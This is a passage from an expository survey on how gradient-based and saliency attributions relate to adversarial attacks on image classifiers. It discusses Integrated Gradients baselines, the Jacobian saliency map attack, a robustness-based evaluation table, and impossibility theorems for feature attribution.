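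How an attack converts scores into a step can matter more than the scores. In *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024) began with an attack that used a black baseline and fooled the ResNet-18 it was built on every time. When they averaged the scores over six arbitrary baselines, success on the same network fell to 18.6%. When they allowed only baselines that were no brighter than the image at any pixel, success returned to 100%.

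The factor xᵢ − bᵢ causes the collapse. If the output is −2x, and the pixel x is 0.3 in the image and 0.5 in the baseline, the score is (−0.2) × (−2) = 0.4. This is correct, since the output is 0.4 higher than at the baseline. But an attack that subtracts a multiple of this score darkens the pixel, which raises the output, whereas moving the pixel towards the baseline would have lowered it. Ren and colleagues say that explanations prioritise the overall magnitude of the product, while attacks depend on the sign of the gradient. Their final attack also averages over randomly resized and distorted copies of the image. It fooled seven other networks and five defences 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 50.8% for the attack they started from.

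### Choosing pixels instead of a direction

Maps without signs make even worse attack directions. If the margin has the gradient (3, −4), a map of absolute values is (3, 4), which ranks the pixels correctly. But a step against (3, 4) raises the margin by 1.4 per unit of distance, while a step against the gradient lowers it by 5. Grading such a map as a direction would therefore be unfair. One can instead use it to choose which pixels to change and let the attacker decide how.

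The Jacobian-based saliency map attack chooses pixels in this way, although its map takes signs into account. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, computed the derivative of every class's output with respect to every pixel and used these derivatives to push an image towards a chosen class. Under the formula in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018), a pixel scores zero if raising it would lower the target class's output or raise the total of the others. Otherwise its score is the product of the two effects. The attacker changes the pixels with the highest scores, recomputes the map and repeats. Few single pixels both raise the target's output and lower the total of the others, so in practice the attack searches over pairs, as *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) explains.

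On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues reached the chosen class 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784. The matching control changes the same number of random pixels by the same amounts, whereas a random direction of equal L2 length would change every pixel slightly. A stricter control also gives each random pixel's change the sign that most favors the chosen class. To first order, changing 32 random pixels with the best signs has about 4% of the effect of changing all 784 that way, so the comparison would show how much the choice of pixels adds.

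Pixel-selection attacks also show how much an attack's success depends on its procedure. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) reweighted the same saliency maps by the network's output probabilities and the pixel values, which made the attacks stronger without making the derivatives more accurate.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, designed a test that reduces this dependence by giving every attribution the same attacker. It works as follows:

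1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores and take the top K.
2. Use PGD to look for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the prediction while altering only those K pixels. A good ranking should need only a small one.
3. Repeat the search with the top K pixels fixed and all the others free. A good ranking should now need a large one.
4. Vary K and report the area under each curve.

Hsieh and colleagues included a random ranking as the control and averaged the results over 100 images. In the table, leave-one-out scores a pixel by the effect of blacking it out. SHAP averages a pixel's effect over many combinations of other pixels, and the mask method learns which regions to blur. Greedy-AS, Hsieh and colleagues' own method, selects pixels specifically to do well on this test.

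| Ranking | MNIST, only top pixels change (lower is better) | ImageNet, only top pixels change (lower is better) | ImageNet, top pixels fixed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| Gradient | 91.7 | 45.5 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.0 | 46.3 | 26.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 104.4 | 58.5 | 22.3 |
| SHAP | 101.5 | 60.0 | 18.3 |
| Blurring mask | 176.6 | 158.0 | 21.6 |
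| Random | 193.8 | 56.1 | 18.0 |

Every method beat the random ranking on MNIST, but leave-one-out, SHAP and the blurring mask did worse than random on ImageNet when the attacker could change only the top-ranked pixels. The attacker optimises the perturbation for the random pixels too, so the random control is harder to beat in this test than in a comparison of directions.

The gradient scores well partly because of how the measure is defined. For a linear output, the size of the smallest perturbation within a set of pixels that changes the class equals the margin divided by the length of the gradient within that set. Ranking pixels by the gradient's absolute values is therefore the best possible strategy, whatever a human reader considers important. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) proves a related result for any network with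 a unique closest adversarial example: the pixels that this example changes achieve the best possible score when only the chosen pixels can change. But under an L2 limit, the closest adversarial example usually changes nearly every pixel, so we can learn little from this result about short lists of pixels.

Another objection is that the altered images may be unlike anything the network was trained on. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) raises this objection against perturbation tests in general, including this one, and proposes changing the model or the training data instead of the test image. Hsieh and colleagues chose small perturbations because the usual alternative, blacking pixels out, has a worse bias, which favours bright pixels and can miss a dark dog entirely. The objection matters more if the attribution is meant to show what the network relies on in ordinary photographs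 than if it is meant to describe the network's behaviour near an image, since that behaviour includes adversarial examples.

Hsieh and colleagues' measure agreed to some extent with other tests. Greedy-AS also did well when they deleted or inserted pixels in order of importance, although SHAP beat it at deletion on ImageNet. They suspect that SHAP benefited from pixels that are easy to exploit but mean nothing to a person. One could suspect the same of any ranking that does well under attack, including Greedy-AS. They reply that the regions Greedy-AS selects can still be meaningful, and their pictures show it concentrating on the animals in the photographs.

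Attacks can also help to build attributions. In *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the black baseline of Integrated Gradients with an adversarial example and summed gradients along the attack's path. The scores then account for the change from one prediction to another, which avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline. They report an average improvement of 32.6% over other methods on insertion and deletion scores across five ImageNet networks, though the benefit varied with the attack they used. This is evidence that attacks contain information useful for explanations, but insertion and deletion also alter images, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs still applies.

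### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can fail to predict the effects of small changes. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the image and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

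Suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires a score of 1 whether the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 or climbs to 2 halfway and then falls back to 1. But increasing the input slightly raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for any number of features. Suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input, such as rising or falling. The sensitivity of a test is the share of one kind of model that it identifies correctly, and its specificity is the share for the other kind. Taking the worst case over all models, the theorem states that

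specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which a coin toss also achieves. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. It needs a class of models rich enough to include such constructions, which neural networks usually are, and a baseline that reaches beyond the neighbourhood in question.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show that these methods fail on typical trained networks, and attacks with Integrated Gradients evidently can succeed. But the methods also fail on models that aren't contrived. For the simple family axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that at x = 1, for a range of baselines, a complete and linear method gets the sign of the slope wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. They proved that one can always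 use the gradient to tell whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. The difficulty arises when equally good models rank the features differently. An attack test uses one fixed network, so it can measure whether a ranking is faithful to that network, but not whether the ranking would stay the same if the network were retrained.

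Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict the attack results more directly. They trained ten networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 20 images and a sample of ten pixels, they varied one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted the effect. On images, all the methods, including the gradient and SmoothGrad, did about as well as random guessing. On tabular data with few features, the local methods sometimes did much better.

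Yet gradients beat random directions by a wide margin in attacks on the same three datasets. The two results are compatible because an attack can succeed without being right about any particular pixel. As with the sign attacks, a slight advantage per pixel can decide the outcome when it adds up over thousands of pixels, even if it barely shows in a test of ten. A successful attack is therefore good evidence about the attribution as a whole, taken as a direction, but weak evidence about any one pixel's score. The settings also differed. Bilodeau and colleagues gave SmoothGrad a noise variance of 0.1, which puts the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image about 17.5 away from the original, nearly six times the largest distance that tuning selected for the attacks by Torop and colleagues.

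Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then testing the model on it directly, with many altered inputs if necessary. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a model with a bounded slope is sensitive to ten given pixels more than 90% of the time. By this standard, attack success is the right measure if the goal is to find a small step that changes the prediction. Someone who wants to know whether an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark would learn more by altering the watermark.
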